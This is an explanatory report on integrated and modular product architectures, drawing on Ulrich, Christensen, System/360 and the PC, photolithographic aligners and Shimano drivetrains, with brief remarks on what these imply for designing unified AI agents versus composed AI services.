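# Integrated and modular product architectures over a technology's life cycle, and what they imply for AI agents and AI services

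## What integrated and modular architectures are

Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen argued that tightly integrated designs win while a product is not yet good enough for its users. Once the product offers more than they can use, modular designs win, because buyers begin to care more about getting exactly what they need and getting it soon. He used computers and cars as examples in a 2004 talk, which Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014) reproduces. People who build with AI now face a similar choice between one system that does many kinds of work and several narrower systems that pass work to each other. If Christensen was right, the better choice depends on how far AI still falls short of what its users need, and should change as that gap closes.

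### Functions, parts and interfaces

A product architecture is how designers assign a product's functions to its parts and how those parts depend on one another. In *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, Karl Ulrich (1995) defines it as the arrangement of functions, the mapping from functions to physical components, and the specification of the interfaces between interacting components. By function he means what a product does, as opposed to what it physically is. He counts software routines as components, so the definition covers software as well as hardware.

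His running example is a small cargo trailer. It has to connect to the vehicle, keep weather off the cargo, reduce air drag, support the load, cushion the ride and carry the weight to the road. In one design, each function has its own component: hitch, box, fairing, bed, springs and wheels. In the other, the body is a slotted shell in two halves, and the strip between two slots bends like a leaf spring. This one shell keeps weather off the cargo, supports the load and cushions the ride. Changing this second trailer's suspension would require redesigning its body.

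An interface is the stated set of rules by which two parts connect and exchange material, energy or information. For the first trailer's box and bed, the rules cover the dimensions of the surfaces that touch, the positions and sizes of the bolt holes, and the greatest force the joint has to bear. Parts can also have an interface without touching, as a remote control and a television do through an infrared link. Ulrich calls two components coupled if a change to one requires a change to the other before the product works correctly. He counts only changes that somebody might usefully want to make, because otherwise nearly all components would be coupled. Making one part 1,000°C hotter, for example, would require redesigning its neighbours.

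Ulrich defines a modular architecture as one in which each function has its own component and the interfaces between components are free of coupling. He calls a design that fails either condition "integral". Christensen's term was "interdependent", and this report uses "integrated" for both. A design can meet one condition but not the other. For example, electric plugs and sockets divide functions between them in the same way across countries, but a plug from one country may not fit a socket in another. Fixson and Park (2007) use this example in *The Power of Integrality* to explain why they score the two conditions separately.

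Christensen's theory focuses on the interfaces between a product's parts. The Christensen Institute's *Modularity Theory* calls an interface interdependent if nobody can create one part independently of the other, and modular if it is specified so completely that it doesn't matter who makes the parts. In this sense, a modular architecture is a design whose parts meet only at specified interfaces, so people can design and replace each one separately. In an integrated architecture, designers have to work out the parts together, because changing one changes what the others must do.

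The parts of a modular design are called modules, a word that once meant a unit of measurement. In the 1930s, for example, the American industrialist Albert Farwell Bemis proposed that builders size doors, walls and windows in multiples of a four-inch cube (Russell, 2012, *Modularity*). Modules in the modern sense still fit together in a standard way, but each also hides its internals behind an interface, so an engineer can replace one module with another without knowing how either works inside.

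### A matrix of dependencies

Engineers record which parts depend on which in a design structure matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each part. Don Steward published the first formulation in 1981, according to DSMweb's *Design and Structure Matrix (DSM)*. In the convention used in jDSM's *About DSMs*, a mark in row *i* and column *j* means that part *i* depends on part *j*. A part's row therefore shows everything it depends on, and its column shows everything that may have to change when it changes.

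Suppose the box of Ulrich's trailer grips the edge of the bed in a slot. A thicker bed then needs a box with a wider slot, and a heavier box needs a stronger bed. Suppose also that the bed and the springs have to suit each other, and that the hitch has to fit the bed. That makes five dependencies:

| | Box | Bed | Springs | Hitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Box** | – | X | | |
| **Bed** | X | – | X | |
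| **Springs** | | X | – | |
| **Hitch** | | X | | – |

Now the designers add one interface rule: the box bolts to the flat top of the bed, through holes in fixed positions, and puts no more than a stated force on the joint. The thickness of the bed no longer matters to the box, and the weight of the box no longer matters to the bed so long as it stays under the limit. Two marks disappear:

| | Box | Bed | Springs | Hitch |
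|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Box** | – | | | |
| **Bed** | | – | X | |
| **Springs** | | X | – | |
| **Hitch** | | X | | – |

The rule saves more work than two marks out of five would suggest, because changing one part can force changes to others. Before the rule, a heavier box could force a new bed, which could then force new springs and a new hitch. With the rule, only the box has to change. However, somebody has to set the force limit for the heaviest box that anyone is likely to fit, so every buyer with a light box tows a stronger bed than they need.

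With four parts, a designer can see all this without a table. The table becomes useful when a thousand engineers have to agree on a design, as in the example that opens Scientific American's *The Design Structure Matrix*. The cells can also hold numbers instead of marks. Fixson and Park rated each interface in bicycle drivetrains from −2 to +2 for the mechanical forces, material, energy and signals that pass across it.

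A rule removes a dependency only if it covers everything that matters. The Christensen Institute gives three conditions for this: the people on both sides must know which attributes of a part are crucial, they must be able to measure those attributes, and there must be no unpredictable dependencies across the interface. Bolt holes and forces easily meet these conditions. But if a certain box vibrated at motorway speed and shook the bed's welds loose, the second matrix would have been missing a mark for that dependency, and nobody could have learned this from the rule.

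### What each design buys

Integration improves the kind of performance that no single part determines. The brightness of a trailer's tail light is what Ulrich calls a local characteristic, because it depends only on the lamp. Fuel efficiency is global, because it depends on mass and every part adds mass. He argues that a modular design can optimize local characteristics, but only an integrated one can optimize global ones. Some high-performance motorcycles, for example, have no separate frame. The cast aluminium casing of the engine and transmission is strong enough to hold the machine together, so the designers saved weight by leaving out the steel tubes, which they could not have done if the engine and frame had to be separate.

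Discussing early computers, Christensen said that standard interfaces leave engineers so few options that they have to settle for less performance than is technically possible, which a company can't do while its product still isn't good enough.

The tradeoff is that an integrated design is hard to change. In a modern car, the wheel, brakes, suspension and fender sit so close together that a slight change to the wheel cover can require a substantial redesign of the brake disc.

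A modular architecture lets people work on components separately, replace them easily and mix them freely. In Ulrich's trailer example, buyers want two kinds of hitch, three kinds of box, three load ratings, three grades of suspension, and a fairing or none, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 different trailers. The modular design needs 13 types of component to make them all (Ulrich gives the total as 12, but his list adds up to 13). The integrated design needs 73, including 27 versions of each half of the shell. This difference matters less if computer-controlled machines can roll and cut each shell to order without special tooling, because a firm can then offer every version of the integrated trailer at a reasonable cost too.

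Being able to work on parts separately matters most when the product is complex. Designers of a modular product must plan more at the start to fix the interfaces, but teams can then design and test their modules in parallel and use the final tests mainly to find unexpected interactions. Designers of an integrated product must stay in constant contact and need more time at the end to tune the whole product. Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, add that modules help a design accommodate future uncertainty, because engineers don't have to get a part right at first if they can replace it later.

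Ulrich thought that the balance usually favours modularity, because in most cases simpler project management far outweighs the loss in performance. He called his paper conceptual and supported it with reasoning and examples, so this is an informed opinion that still needed testing. But he rejected some design theorists' view that a modular architecture is always best. The literature as a whole may be biased towards modularity, since Russell observes that the people who analyse modularity in information systems are usually also its advocates.

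Some of Ulrich's examples don't fit easily with Christensen's claim. Disposable razors, ballpoint pens and single-use cameras sometimes have integrated designs because such designs are cheap to make. The cost of material matters more at high volumes, and a design in which one part does several jobs uses less material. Ballpoint pens are clearly good enough, so a performance shortfall, meaning that the best available product is not good enough for its customers, can't be the only reason to integrate.

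### Mixtures and levels

Most products combine integrated and modular parts. The frameless motorcycle may still have a quite modular ignition system, with its own spark plug, wiring and coil, because the designers gave up modularity only where keeping it would have reduced performance the most. Whether something counts as integrated or modular also depends on the level of analysis. A tyre is highly integrated, yet it fits any rim of the right standard and so serves as a module of the trailer.

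Christensen gave a computing example in the talk that Asymco transcribed. The personal computers that Dell sold were modular, with components from outside suppliers that fitted together according to industry standards, but the Windows operating system inside them was not. He imagined a programmer who asks Microsoft to change 25 lines of Windows so that an application will run much better. Microsoft doesn't dare agree, because nobody knows what else the change would affect, so the application has to conform to Windows instead. Because a product can be modular at one level and integrated at another, a forecast that a technology will become modular is of little use unless it specifies the level.

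### Three meanings of integration

So far "integration" has described the design of a product, but in business writing it just as often describes a firm. A vertically integrated firm owns several successive stages of design or production. Ford, for example, owned even its steel mills in its early days. In *Disruption, disintegration and the dissipation of differentiability*, Christensen, Verlinden and Westerman (2002) state the theory in terms of vertical integration. They divide a market into tiers, groups of customers with a similar level of need. They conclude that vertical integration gives the strongest advantage in tiers where the available products underserve customers, and that it tends to be a disadvantage under overshoot, where products offer more than customers can use.

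The Christensen Institute argues that when two parts depend on each other in unpredictable ways, the same person, team or organization has to develop both, so an integrated product calls for an integrated organization. This is a claim about how well people coordinate, and it could be false in a given industry.

A company can make every part of a product and still sell a modular product. Fixson and Park report that in the early 1980s more than 50 firms made bicycle drivetrain components, and two of them, Shimano and Suntour, made all six kinds, from shifters to hubs. Yet a Shimano derailleur worked as well with a Suntour chain as with a Shimano one. These two firms owned neighbouring parts rather than successive stages of production, but the same point applies to firms that own successive stages. Boeing tried something closer to the opposite with its 787 airliner, spreading the development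 of a tightly coupled product over many outside firms.

In AI, "integrated" and "modular" have a third meaning, which concerns training. End-to-end training means training a whole system to improve its final result, instead of training its stages separately. An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a given task with bounded resources and time, such as a translation of one contract by noon. Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that advanced AI could consist of many such services. A unified agent is a single AI system that plans and carries out many kinds of task itself. Developers assemble a composed system from separate models, agents or services, which exchange work through interfaces.

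A composed system that pays a company's bills might use two models. The first reads each invoice and fills in a form with the payee, the amount and the date. The second checks the form against the original order and issues the payment. If the developers train each model on its own task, the form is a real interface, and they can later swap in a better first model. If they train both models together on whether the right sum reached the right supplier, the first may learn to write amounts in a way that only the second can interpret. The system still has two models and a form, but neither model is sure to work with a replacement for the other. This is true whether one company or two built the models.

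Driverless cars show another way the meanings of "integrated" and "modular" can differ. According to the Christensen Institute, Zoox set out to build the entire vehicle itself, while Aurora built only the "brain" and attached it to ordinary cars and trucks. We can see from this how much each company makes and where its product divides, but not how it trains its driving software, which could be a single network that turns camera images into steering or a chain of models for seeing, predicting and planning.

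Whether an AI system is integrated or modular also depends on the level being examined. A unified agent usually runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, manages the text it has in view and runs its steps. Developers can often replace a tool, such as the search engine, without retraining the model, so the connection between the agent and its tools is modular while the model itself is integrated. A composed system can look like a single assistant to its user.

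## The computer industry from System/360 to the PC, 1964–1995

Around 1960, a company that wanted a computer usually got nearly everything from one maker, including the processor, memory, printers, system software and repairs. By 1995, it could choose among many assemblers of personal computers, whose machines mostly used an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system. This history fits Christensen's theory less neatly than he suggested when he used it as an illustration, because IBM made its computers modular in 1964, when computers were still slow and expensive.

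### Why early makers designed the whole machine

Mainframes, the large computers that whole organizations shared, originally had their instructions wired into their circuits. Each instruction reserved some binary digits for a memory address. On IBM's 7090, from 1959, the address had 15 digits, so a program could reach 2¹⁵ = 32,768 locations. If engineers then developed cheaper memory and wanted to attach four times as much, addresses would need two more digits. The instructions would therefore need a new layout, and the processor would need new circuits to decode them. Customers would then have to convert their old programs to keep using them.

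The factory had to adapt to these changes too, because a new processor could need new circuits. IBM's engineers made this easier in 1957 with the Standard Modular System, a set of circuits with identical dimensions and connecting pins, so one could replace another. But a program written for one IBM computer still didn't run on the next. Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000) quotes Baldwin and Clark as saying that, as a result, designers had to start each new computer from the ground up, and customers could use new technology only by buying a whole new system.

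Firms that could do all of this did well. In the talk that Asymco transcribed, Christensen said that IBM had 70% of the early computer market and made 95% of the industry's profit. Computer History Museum's *IBM System/360* gives a similar share, about two-thirds of the American market in 1961. Christensen's theory predicts this success, but IBM also had a large sales force and many existing customers from its punched-card business, so integrated design can't explain all of it.

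### What IBM standardized

By 1960 IBM was competing with itself. Russell counts seven computer models, made in different places with many incompatible components. According to IBM's own history, customers resented paying again whenever they needed more memory or wanted to run a different application. In 1961 an IBM task force called SPREAD spent two months on the problem. It proposed replacing every existing IBM computer with a single line for both business and technical work, according to the Computer History Museum's *Re-Imagining the Computer*.

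After a fierce debate, IBM scrapped a rival plan, the 8000 series, and chose a single line of computers, which it named System/360. Some of its managers had good technical and commercial arguments for continuing to refine the existing products, which already sold well.

The most important rule in the new design was a common instruction set, a list of the operations that every processor must carry out, with the exact binary form of each. Other rules fixed how disk drives, tape drives and printers connected to the processor. Within these rules, each team could make many decisions on its own. The designers of a cheap model could break an instruction into many small steps that the processor worked through slowly, while the designers of a fast model could build special circuits for the same instruction, and a program would give the same answer on both. The disk drive team could change how a drive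 recorded data as long as it responded to the same commands.

The rules also changed how people worked. Fred Brooks, who managed the software, at first wanted everyone on the project to know about all the other work. According to Russell, he later decided this was impractical and preferred that people see only the interfaces to other components, a principle software engineers call "information hiding".

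The System/360 project cost about $5 billion, twice IBM's revenue for 1962. On April 7, 1964, IBM announced six models and said it would begin shipping them a year later (History of Computer Communications' *The IBM System/360 and the Third Generation of Computing*). The main operating system, OS/360, was meant to run on all but the smallest models, and it arrived late (University of Auckland's history of the machine). The interface rules did little to help the OS/360 programmers, because the operating system was itself a huge program whose parts depended on each other. Brooks later concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because each new person has to coordinate with the others.

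System/360 nevertheless sold very well, and IBM's net income doubled between 1965 and 1969. IBM stayed vertically integrated. It invested in many of the component technologies and set up a management structure to coordinate technical decisions across them, according to *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1999). So for several years the leading computer had a modular architecture and a single maker.

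### Companies that sold one part

IBM had not meant to let other companies supply the parts, but rivals no longer had to build a whole computer to compete with it. They could build a disk drive that plugged into IBM's processor. By the early 1970s several companies sold such "plug-compatible" storage and memory, and some later sold processors. Baldwin (2017) writes in *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* that their products were always cheaper than IBM's and often faster.

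IBM found it hard to keep rival module makers out. Many employees knew the interface rules, and IBM couldn't patent the rules because most were simple protocols that solved no hard technical problem. It tried changing its prices, contract terms and interfaces, and it sued some of the newcomers for stealing trade secrets. The courts mostly upheld its claims but awarded small damages, and many of the companies survived. By Baldwin and Clark's count, more than 200 firms had entered the wider computer industry by 1980, and 80% of them made modules instead of whole systems. Customers gained a choice of supplier for each part, a benefit that Baldwin and Clark later tried to value mathematically.

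Software became a separate business at about the same time. IBM had included most of its programs in the price of the hardware, so independent software companies had to compete with products that seemed free. In June 1969 IBM announced that it would charge separately for much of its software and support. The architecture of System/360 did not change, but customers now had a reason to ask whether another company's program was better value, and the common instruction set meant that a software company could sell the same program to many of them.

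Minicomputer makers, the best known of which was Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), entered the market below IBM with smaller machines that a single department could afford. Baldwin argues that most newcomers of the 1970s lacked the money to make everything themselves, so they bought some parts and let other firms supply add-ons. These categories are rough, since DEC still counted as vertically integrated by the standards of the next decade.

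DEC began to collapse around 1988, along with other minicomputer makers such as Data General, Prime and Wang. Andy Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, told Christensen that DEC's engineers could easily have designed a personal computer. But a typical DEC machine sold for $250,000, and the company needed a gross margin of about 45% to pay for its sales staff and support. A personal computer sold for $2,000, and its margin was falling from 40% towards 20%. If Grove was right, DEC failed because it couldn't make money from cheap computers, and a more modular minicomputer would not have saved it.

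### The IBM PC and its clones

IBM's managers had learned from the plug-compatible makers that they could let other firms make parts of a modular system and still make money if IBM controlled how the system evolved. Two of them, William Lowe and Don Estridge, used this idea to get IBM into small computers quickly. They had many suppliers to choose from because the microcomputer market had been growing by almost 50% a year. The IBM PC of 1981 used an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system, and IBM let other companies sell programs and add-on hardware for it.

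IBM kept control of the BIOS, a small program, stored on a chip, that connected the operating system to the hardware. Competitors could not legally copy its code, but they could reproduce what it did. At Compaq, one group of engineers wrote down how the BIOS behaved, and another group, who had not seen IBM's code, wrote a new program that behaved the same way. Microsoft was free to sell its operating system to other computer makers, and Intel was free to sell them its processors. Companies could therefore make clones, computers that ran the same software as IBM's, and IBM lost market share and profit to the clone makers. Microsoft and Intel took over the design rules of the PC and much of the profit. Christensen later tried to generalize the reasons for this shift.

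### Grove's chart

In *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996), Grove drew the change as two diagrams. The first shows the old industry as vertical columns, one each for companies such as IBM, DEC, Sperry Univac and Wang, running from chips through computers, operating systems and applications to sales. The second shows these stages as horizontal layers, with different companies competing in each. Grove wrote that even in retrospect he couldn't say exactly when the industry had changed.

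Baldwin, with Michael Jacobides and Reza Dizaji, checked Grove's picture against stock market values. They assigned the value of the industry's companies to layers and mapped the 14 largest firms in four different years:

| Year | Largest company | IBM | Columns and layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | IBM | First, with over half the industry's value | Vertically integrated firms held the top five places |
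| 1990 | IBM | First, but much reduced | Vertically integrated firms still dominated; packaged software had over 10% |
| 1995 | Microsoft | Second | The layers had about three-quarters of the value |
| 2000 | Cisco | Fifth | No vertically integrated firms remained among the largest |

Baldwin's figures support Grove's account and put most of the change between 1990 and 1995. However, they measure market value rather than sales. Market value depends on the profit investors expect, and an internet bubble had inflated those expectations in 2000. The maps also leave out private companies, so Microsoft, which went public in 1986, could not appear in the first one. Finally, the maps show which stages a company owned, which is only indirect evidence of how companies designed computers.

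### Modules before System/360

Baldwin and Clark trace the industry's break-up to the design of System/360, which they call the first modular computer family. Russell calls their history an "origin myth", and modular electronics did exist before System/360. The US National Bureau of Standards, working for the Navy, had completed a modular design for military electronics by 1949 and published an account of the programme, Project Tinkertoy, in 1953. In a 1956 promotional film, IBM's military division credited modular construction with solving the problems of space, weight, reliability and maintenance in an airborne computer, and compared the design to a child's toy bunk beds. DEC's first products, in the late 1950s, were Digital Laboratory Modules, boxes of circuitry that engineers could plug together.

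Russell is right that the word and the idea are older than System/360. He calls a system modular only if its makers did, so he traces how people talked about design as well as how they did it. The earlier modules were mostly standard packages of circuits. They made a machine easier to manufacture and repair, but they didn't let a customer keep the same programs when moving to a bigger computer. System/360 did, and Baldwin and Clark's account of the industry depends on this kind of modularity.

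His examples fit Christensen's theory poorly for a different reason, which is that neither the Bureau nor the designers of the airborne computer had more performance than they could use. The Bureau wanted modules so that factories could expand production quickly in an emergency, and the designers had tight limits on space and weight.

### Other causes of the break-up

A modular architecture allowed separate firms to supply the parts of a computer, but more than 20 years passed between the announcement of System/360 and the sharp change in Baldwin's maps. Something else must have helped determine the timing.

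Antitrust policy is one possible explanation. According to Langlois's *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, Congress and the Justice Department both worked against IBM's dominance. The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969, five months before IBM announced separate prices for software, and didn't drop the case until 1982. The suit plausibly made IBM more willing to charge separately and more careful about how it treated smaller competitors. But antitrust policy can't explain why DEC and Wang declined, since the government wasn't trying to break them up.

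IBM's haste probably mattered too. Lowe and Estridge's team had about a year to produce the PC, and buying the processor and operating system was much faster than developing them. With more time, IBM might have designed its own and kept clones off the market. The deadline explains why the PC in particular was so open, but not why companies were already selling the parts. Baldwin attributes the existence of those suppliers largely to the earlier trade in plug-compatible equipment and microcomputers.

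Grove suspected that falling chip prices caused the whole change, and Baldwin describes how they could have. Under Moore's law, the number of circuits on a chip was predicted to double every 18 months to two years, and better chips kept arriving whether or not computer makers were ready for them. A company like IBM would rather delay a new model while the old one still sells. But in the 1970s, chip makers were racing each other and Japanese rivals, and anyone could buy their latest products. A computer maker that delayed would lose customers to one that didn't, so a design that let it replace the processor without changing everything else became more valuable. But the chips themselves became larger and more tightly integrated as engineers fitted more onto each one.

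Bresnahan and Greenstein studied thirty years of the industry and concluded that competition between platforms, such as System/360 and the PC, mattered more than competition between firms. New platforms first served new groups of customers, where they faced little competition from established platforms, and later spread into older markets. The PC started in homes and small offices, then moved into work that minicomputers had done. On this account, cheap chips and new customers could have brought down the old firms even if the PC had been an integrated design, though probably more slowly, since fewer companies would have been working to improve it. We can't estimate how much more slowly from the history of one industry.

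### The problem of dates

Christensen said that companies had to be integrated during the industry's first two decades because computers weren't good enough. This holds up fairly well for firms, since IBM remained vertically integrated until the 1980s, but not for products, because IBM adopted a modular architecture in the middle of those two decades and its customers rushed to buy the new machines.

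A defender of the theory could reply that "good enough" depends on the customer and on the kind of performance. Many businesses in 1964 may have had enough speed for their payrolls but no way to move to a larger machine without rewriting their programs. Customers who needed the most speed could buy the Control Data 6600, which was faster than any IBM computer of its day. A small team under Seymour Cray had designed it as an integrated whole, as the theory predicts for the most demanding customers. But if a shortage of compatibility can favour modular designs while a shortage of speed favours integrated ones, we can't predict anything until we know which shortage matters most to customers.

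The PC raises the same difficulty. Christensen called its early design "prematurely modular" and said Apple's integrated Macintosh was easier to use and crashed much less often. He also recalled that a PC with Intel's 286 chip, which came out in 1982, couldn't keep up with a person typing. By his description, the PC was not good enough in the mid-1980s, yet clone makers were already building businesses on it.

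## System redesigns that specialized firms missed, 1990–2008

The computer industry moved from whole machines to separately sold parts, and most researchers who studied other products found the same shift. In such an industry, a company can do well by making one part better than anyone else, as long as the way the parts fit together stays the same. In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied what happens when that arrangement changes, and why experienced companies sometimes lose their market to a product with very little new technology. In the mid-1950s, for example, RCA's engineers built a prototype of a portable transistor radio, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony used such a radio to enter the American market. RCA had great difficulty matching Sony's radios, even though Sony made them for many years with technology licensed from RCA.

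Henderson and Clark sort innovations by whether they change the core ideas behind a product's parts and whether they change the links between the parts. Most of their examples concern a company that makes large ceiling fans:

| | Core ideas stay the same | Core ideas change |
|---|---|---|
| **Links stay the same** | Incremental: a better blade or a stronger motor | Modular: a digital dialling device replaces an analogue one in a telephone |
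| **Links change** | Architectural: a portable fan | Radical: central air conditioning |

An architectural innovation changes how a product's parts work together but leaves the core ideas behind them largely unchanged. The parts can change too, and a new size or shape for one part often triggers the innovation by creating new interactions with the others. Like a ceiling fan, a portable fan has a blade, a motor and a control system, but the weight of its housing may now affect how well the blade works. Henderson and Clark add that the four types of innovation differ only by degree.

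### What a firm stops noticing

Designers of a new technology try many arrangements. Early cars ran on petrol, electricity or steam, and some had tillers instead of steering wheels. Eventually most makers settle on a dominant design, a basic arrangement that they don't reconsider with each new model, and compete by improving the parts.

A company's knowledge of the arrangement then becomes part of how its people work. A fan maker has its motor and blade groups meet every week because the motor and blade affect each other. The controller's designers learn to pay attention to the motor's torque and ignore details such as what it is made of. Engineers who want a quieter fan look first at how the motor interacts with its housing, because that worked last time. Henderson and Clark call these habits communication channels, information filters and problem-solving strategies. They save time because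 people can follow them without thinking about the reasons.

When the arrangement changes, some of these habits become wrong without clear warning. The motor and blade groups still meet every week, and may not find out that they are discussing the wrong things until the product fails. In the 1970s, for example, engineers at one carmaker used their usual methods to design a bonnet from a stronger steel that allowed thinner panels, and the bonnet shook with the engine's vibrations. Those methods had worked with ordinary steel, although no one knew quite why.

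After noticing the problem, the company has to learn the new interactions and work out which of its old habits still help. A newcomer has to learn the interactions too, but it can organize its teams around the new design from the start.

### Five generations of chip-making machines

Henderson and Clark's main evidence comes from photolithographic aligners, machines used to make computer chips. A chip maker coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines light on it through a patterned mask. The light changes the exposed parts of the coating so that the maker can strip them away, leaving the pattern on the wafer. The maker may repeat this up to twenty times, and each layer must line up precisely with the one before. The aligner positions the mask and wafer, holds them still and exposes the wafer to light.

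The researchers collected data on research spending and sales revenue for every aligner development project from 1962 to 1986. They also interviewed more than a hundred people, including the senior design engineer on each project where possible, and sent them the written histories to correct.

The first machines, contact aligners, pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. Proximity aligners left a small gap between the two. Scanners projected an image of the mask onto the wafer with mirrors. Steppers projected it through a lens onto one area of the wafer at a time, and a second generation of steppers aligned each area separately and used larger lenses. All of them used visible light, a mask, and a mechanism to hold the mask and wafer in place. The table gives each firm's share of all sales of that type of machine up to 1986, adjusted for inflation:

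| Generation | Leading firm | Share of the previous generation's leader |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity aligner | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First steppers | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second steppers | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The leader changed with each generation, although the established firm had nearly always invested heavily in the next one. The figures for the second-generation steppers are the least certain, because those machines had only just come to market. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve, Part II* (1992), Christensen reported a similar pattern in disk drives, where newcomers had an advantage in architectural innovation but not in new components.

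### What Kasper misread

Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. In five years, its skilled designers had reduced the smallest feature their machines could print from fifteen microns to five. In 1973, Kasper also became the first company to sell a contact aligner that could also work with a gap between the mask and the wafer. Nearly half the machines it sold from 1974 had this capability, but customers rarely used it. Kasper's sales fell until it left the industry in 1981, while Canon's proximity aligner, which had the same components, came into wide use.

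Contact and proximity aligners differ in what they require of the mechanism that sets the gap between the mask and the wafer. In a contact aligner, the mechanism only separates the two while the operator lines them up. Its accuracy hardly matters, because the surfaces become parallel when they touch. In a proximity aligner they never touch, so the mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and exactly parallel to the wafer during the exposure. Its accuracy then depends as much on how it connects to the rest of the machine as on its own design. Kasper modified its old mechanism slightly and treated the new aligner as a routine addition to its product line.

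When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in the customers' wafer processing, which it believed had caused most of the trouble with its contact aligners. A Kasper team then examined Canon's machine and concluded that it was merely a copy of Kasper's own. The team had judged it by the criteria they used for contact aligners, so they missed the redesigned gap mechanism. GCA later called Nikon's stepper a mere copy of its own. GCA's engineers worked in groups organized by component, and few were responsible for understanding how the components interacted.

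Henderson and Clark acknowledge that Kasper had other problems, including frequent changes of top management and difficulties with high-volume manufacturing. They chose this industry partly because it contained several architectural innovations, so we can't infer from their study how often such innovations defeat established firms in general.

### The modularity trap

Kasper and GCA designed whole machines, whereas a company that buys its parts from specialists may have even fewer people who understand how the parts interact. Chesbrough and Kusunoki argue in *The modularity trap* (1999) that companies organize themselves around modules while the interfaces are stable, and then can't cope when a new technology makes the parts depend on each other again.

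The heads that read data from hard disks show how a redesign can cause trouble for specialized firms. Older thin-film heads used the same tiny coil to write and read, and drive makers could buy them from a supplier. In the 1990s, magnetoresistive heads replaced them. These contain a strip of material whose electrical resistance changes with the magnetic field, which lets them read weaker signals and drive makers pack data more densely. But their performance depended on the surface of the disk, the head's height above it and the circuits that decoded the signal. Until engineers understood these dependencies, nobody could write a complete specification for the head. A company that developed heads, disks and circuits itself could adjust them together, while one that bought them separately had to get several suppliers to coordinate their changes. The new heads were also hard to manufacture, however,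 so poor coordination may not explain all the trouble drive makers had with them.

Chesbrough returned to disk drives in *Towards a dynamics of modularity* (2005) and argued that a company's past choices can make the modularity trap worse. For example, a drive maker that has closed its laboratory for heads can't quickly rebuild one. Integrated firms can also be trapped when products become modular. Nakagawa's *How Do Firms Compete When Faced with Architectural Changes?* (2006) studied makers of optical storage media and described both "integrity traps" and modularity traps, since any change of architecture can leave a firm with the wrong kind of knowledge.

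### How Shimano made bicycles less modular

Bicycle drivetrains returned to an integrated design because one company chose to make the change, whereas in disk drives a new technology forced it. Fixson and Park followed the drivetrain industry from the early 1980s, when a rider could combine almost any maker's parts, to 1990.

Until the mid-1980s, cyclists had to adjust a lever carefully to change gear. In 1985 Shimano introduced index shifting, in which the lever clicks into preset positions that each line the chain up with one sprocket. To make this work, Shimano redesigned the shifter, derailleur, freewheel and chain as a set that no longer worked with other makers' parts. Its main competitors released their own index systems in 1986 and 1987, also as incompatible sets. In 1989 Shimano added the hub to its set, along with a new freewheel that let riders change gear while pedalling hard.

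The share of new road bicycle models with all their drivetrain parts from one supplier rose from 13% in 1985 to 94% in 1990. By then, Shimano's parts were on 57% of road models and 78% of mountain models. In the early 1980s, its share had been between 12% and 20%, depending on the part. Fixson and Park measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of firms' squared percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. For road bicycle hubs, it rose from 1,000 in 1984 to 4,150 in 1990. Most of the 1990 figure comes from the three largest firms (57² + 28² + 11² = 4,154). Fixson and Park call the result a near-monopoly, which fits mountain bicycles better than road bicycles, where the Italian firm Campagnolo still had 28%. They also counted models offered rather than bicycles sold.

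After the redesign, small firms that made one or two parts lost most of the products their parts could attach to. Firms that made full sets could still compete, but they needed several years to match Shimano because it was hard to see which features made its set work so well. Fixson and Park also checked whether advertising or prices could explain Shimano's success. They found no significant difference in advertising between the three main firms, all of which sold sets across the price range. However, Shimano gave dealers free tools and training. The company kept growing and was worth $1.6 billion by 2006, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Shimano And The High-End Road Bike Industry*.

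Shimano had tried something similar in the early 1980s with incompatible parts designed to reduce air drag. Most customers saw no value in them, dealers resented having to buy special tools, and Shimano went back to interchangeable parts. So integration could succeed only if buyers wanted the extra performance.

### Movement in both directions

Christensen, Verlinden and Westerman allow for such reversals, arguing that integrated designs regain their advantage if customers begin to need more than modular products can deliver. Mountain bicycles fit this argument well, because a rider on rough ground needs to keep both hands on the handlebar. Shimano's index system was on only 3% of road models in 1985, its first year on road bicycles, but on half of mountain models in 1987, its first year on mountain bicycles. Part of this difference may be because the system had already proved itself on road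 bicycles by 1987.

Road bicycles are a harder case. By 1984 riders had been changing gear with ordinary levers for decades, and an observer could reasonably have called the parts good enough. By 1990 nearly every new model had an index system. Any performance shortfall became evident only when the new product sold, because customers may seem satisfied just because they haven't seen anything better.

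Researchers disagree about how long reversals last. Fixson and Park cite a study of Fanuc's numerical controllers, which guide machine tools. It found that the microprocessor made the controllers' design more integrated, but that the design became more modular again within a few years. MacDuffie (2013) argues that an industry broken up into specialists rarely stays that way, because firms that outsource can discover unexpected dependencies and take work back. Either way, a forecaster can't assume that a modular industry will stay modular. AI developers make a similar reversal when they replace a chain of separately trained models with one network trained end to end.

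### Canon, and the problem of hindsight

Canon is the obvious test of Henderson and Clark's argument, because it led one generation of aligners and survived the next ones. Gans (2016), in *When innovations threaten the organizational model*, attributes Canon's survival to its tightly knit teams, whose members had worked on several generations of the technology. Canon was often a few years late with a new type of machine, but its engineers could learn from rivals' designs and change the arrangement of the parts as well as the parts themselves. This supports Henderson and Clark's explanation, since Canon wasn't organized in the way they say causes the problem. However, Gans points out that specialized teams are more efficient at improving components.

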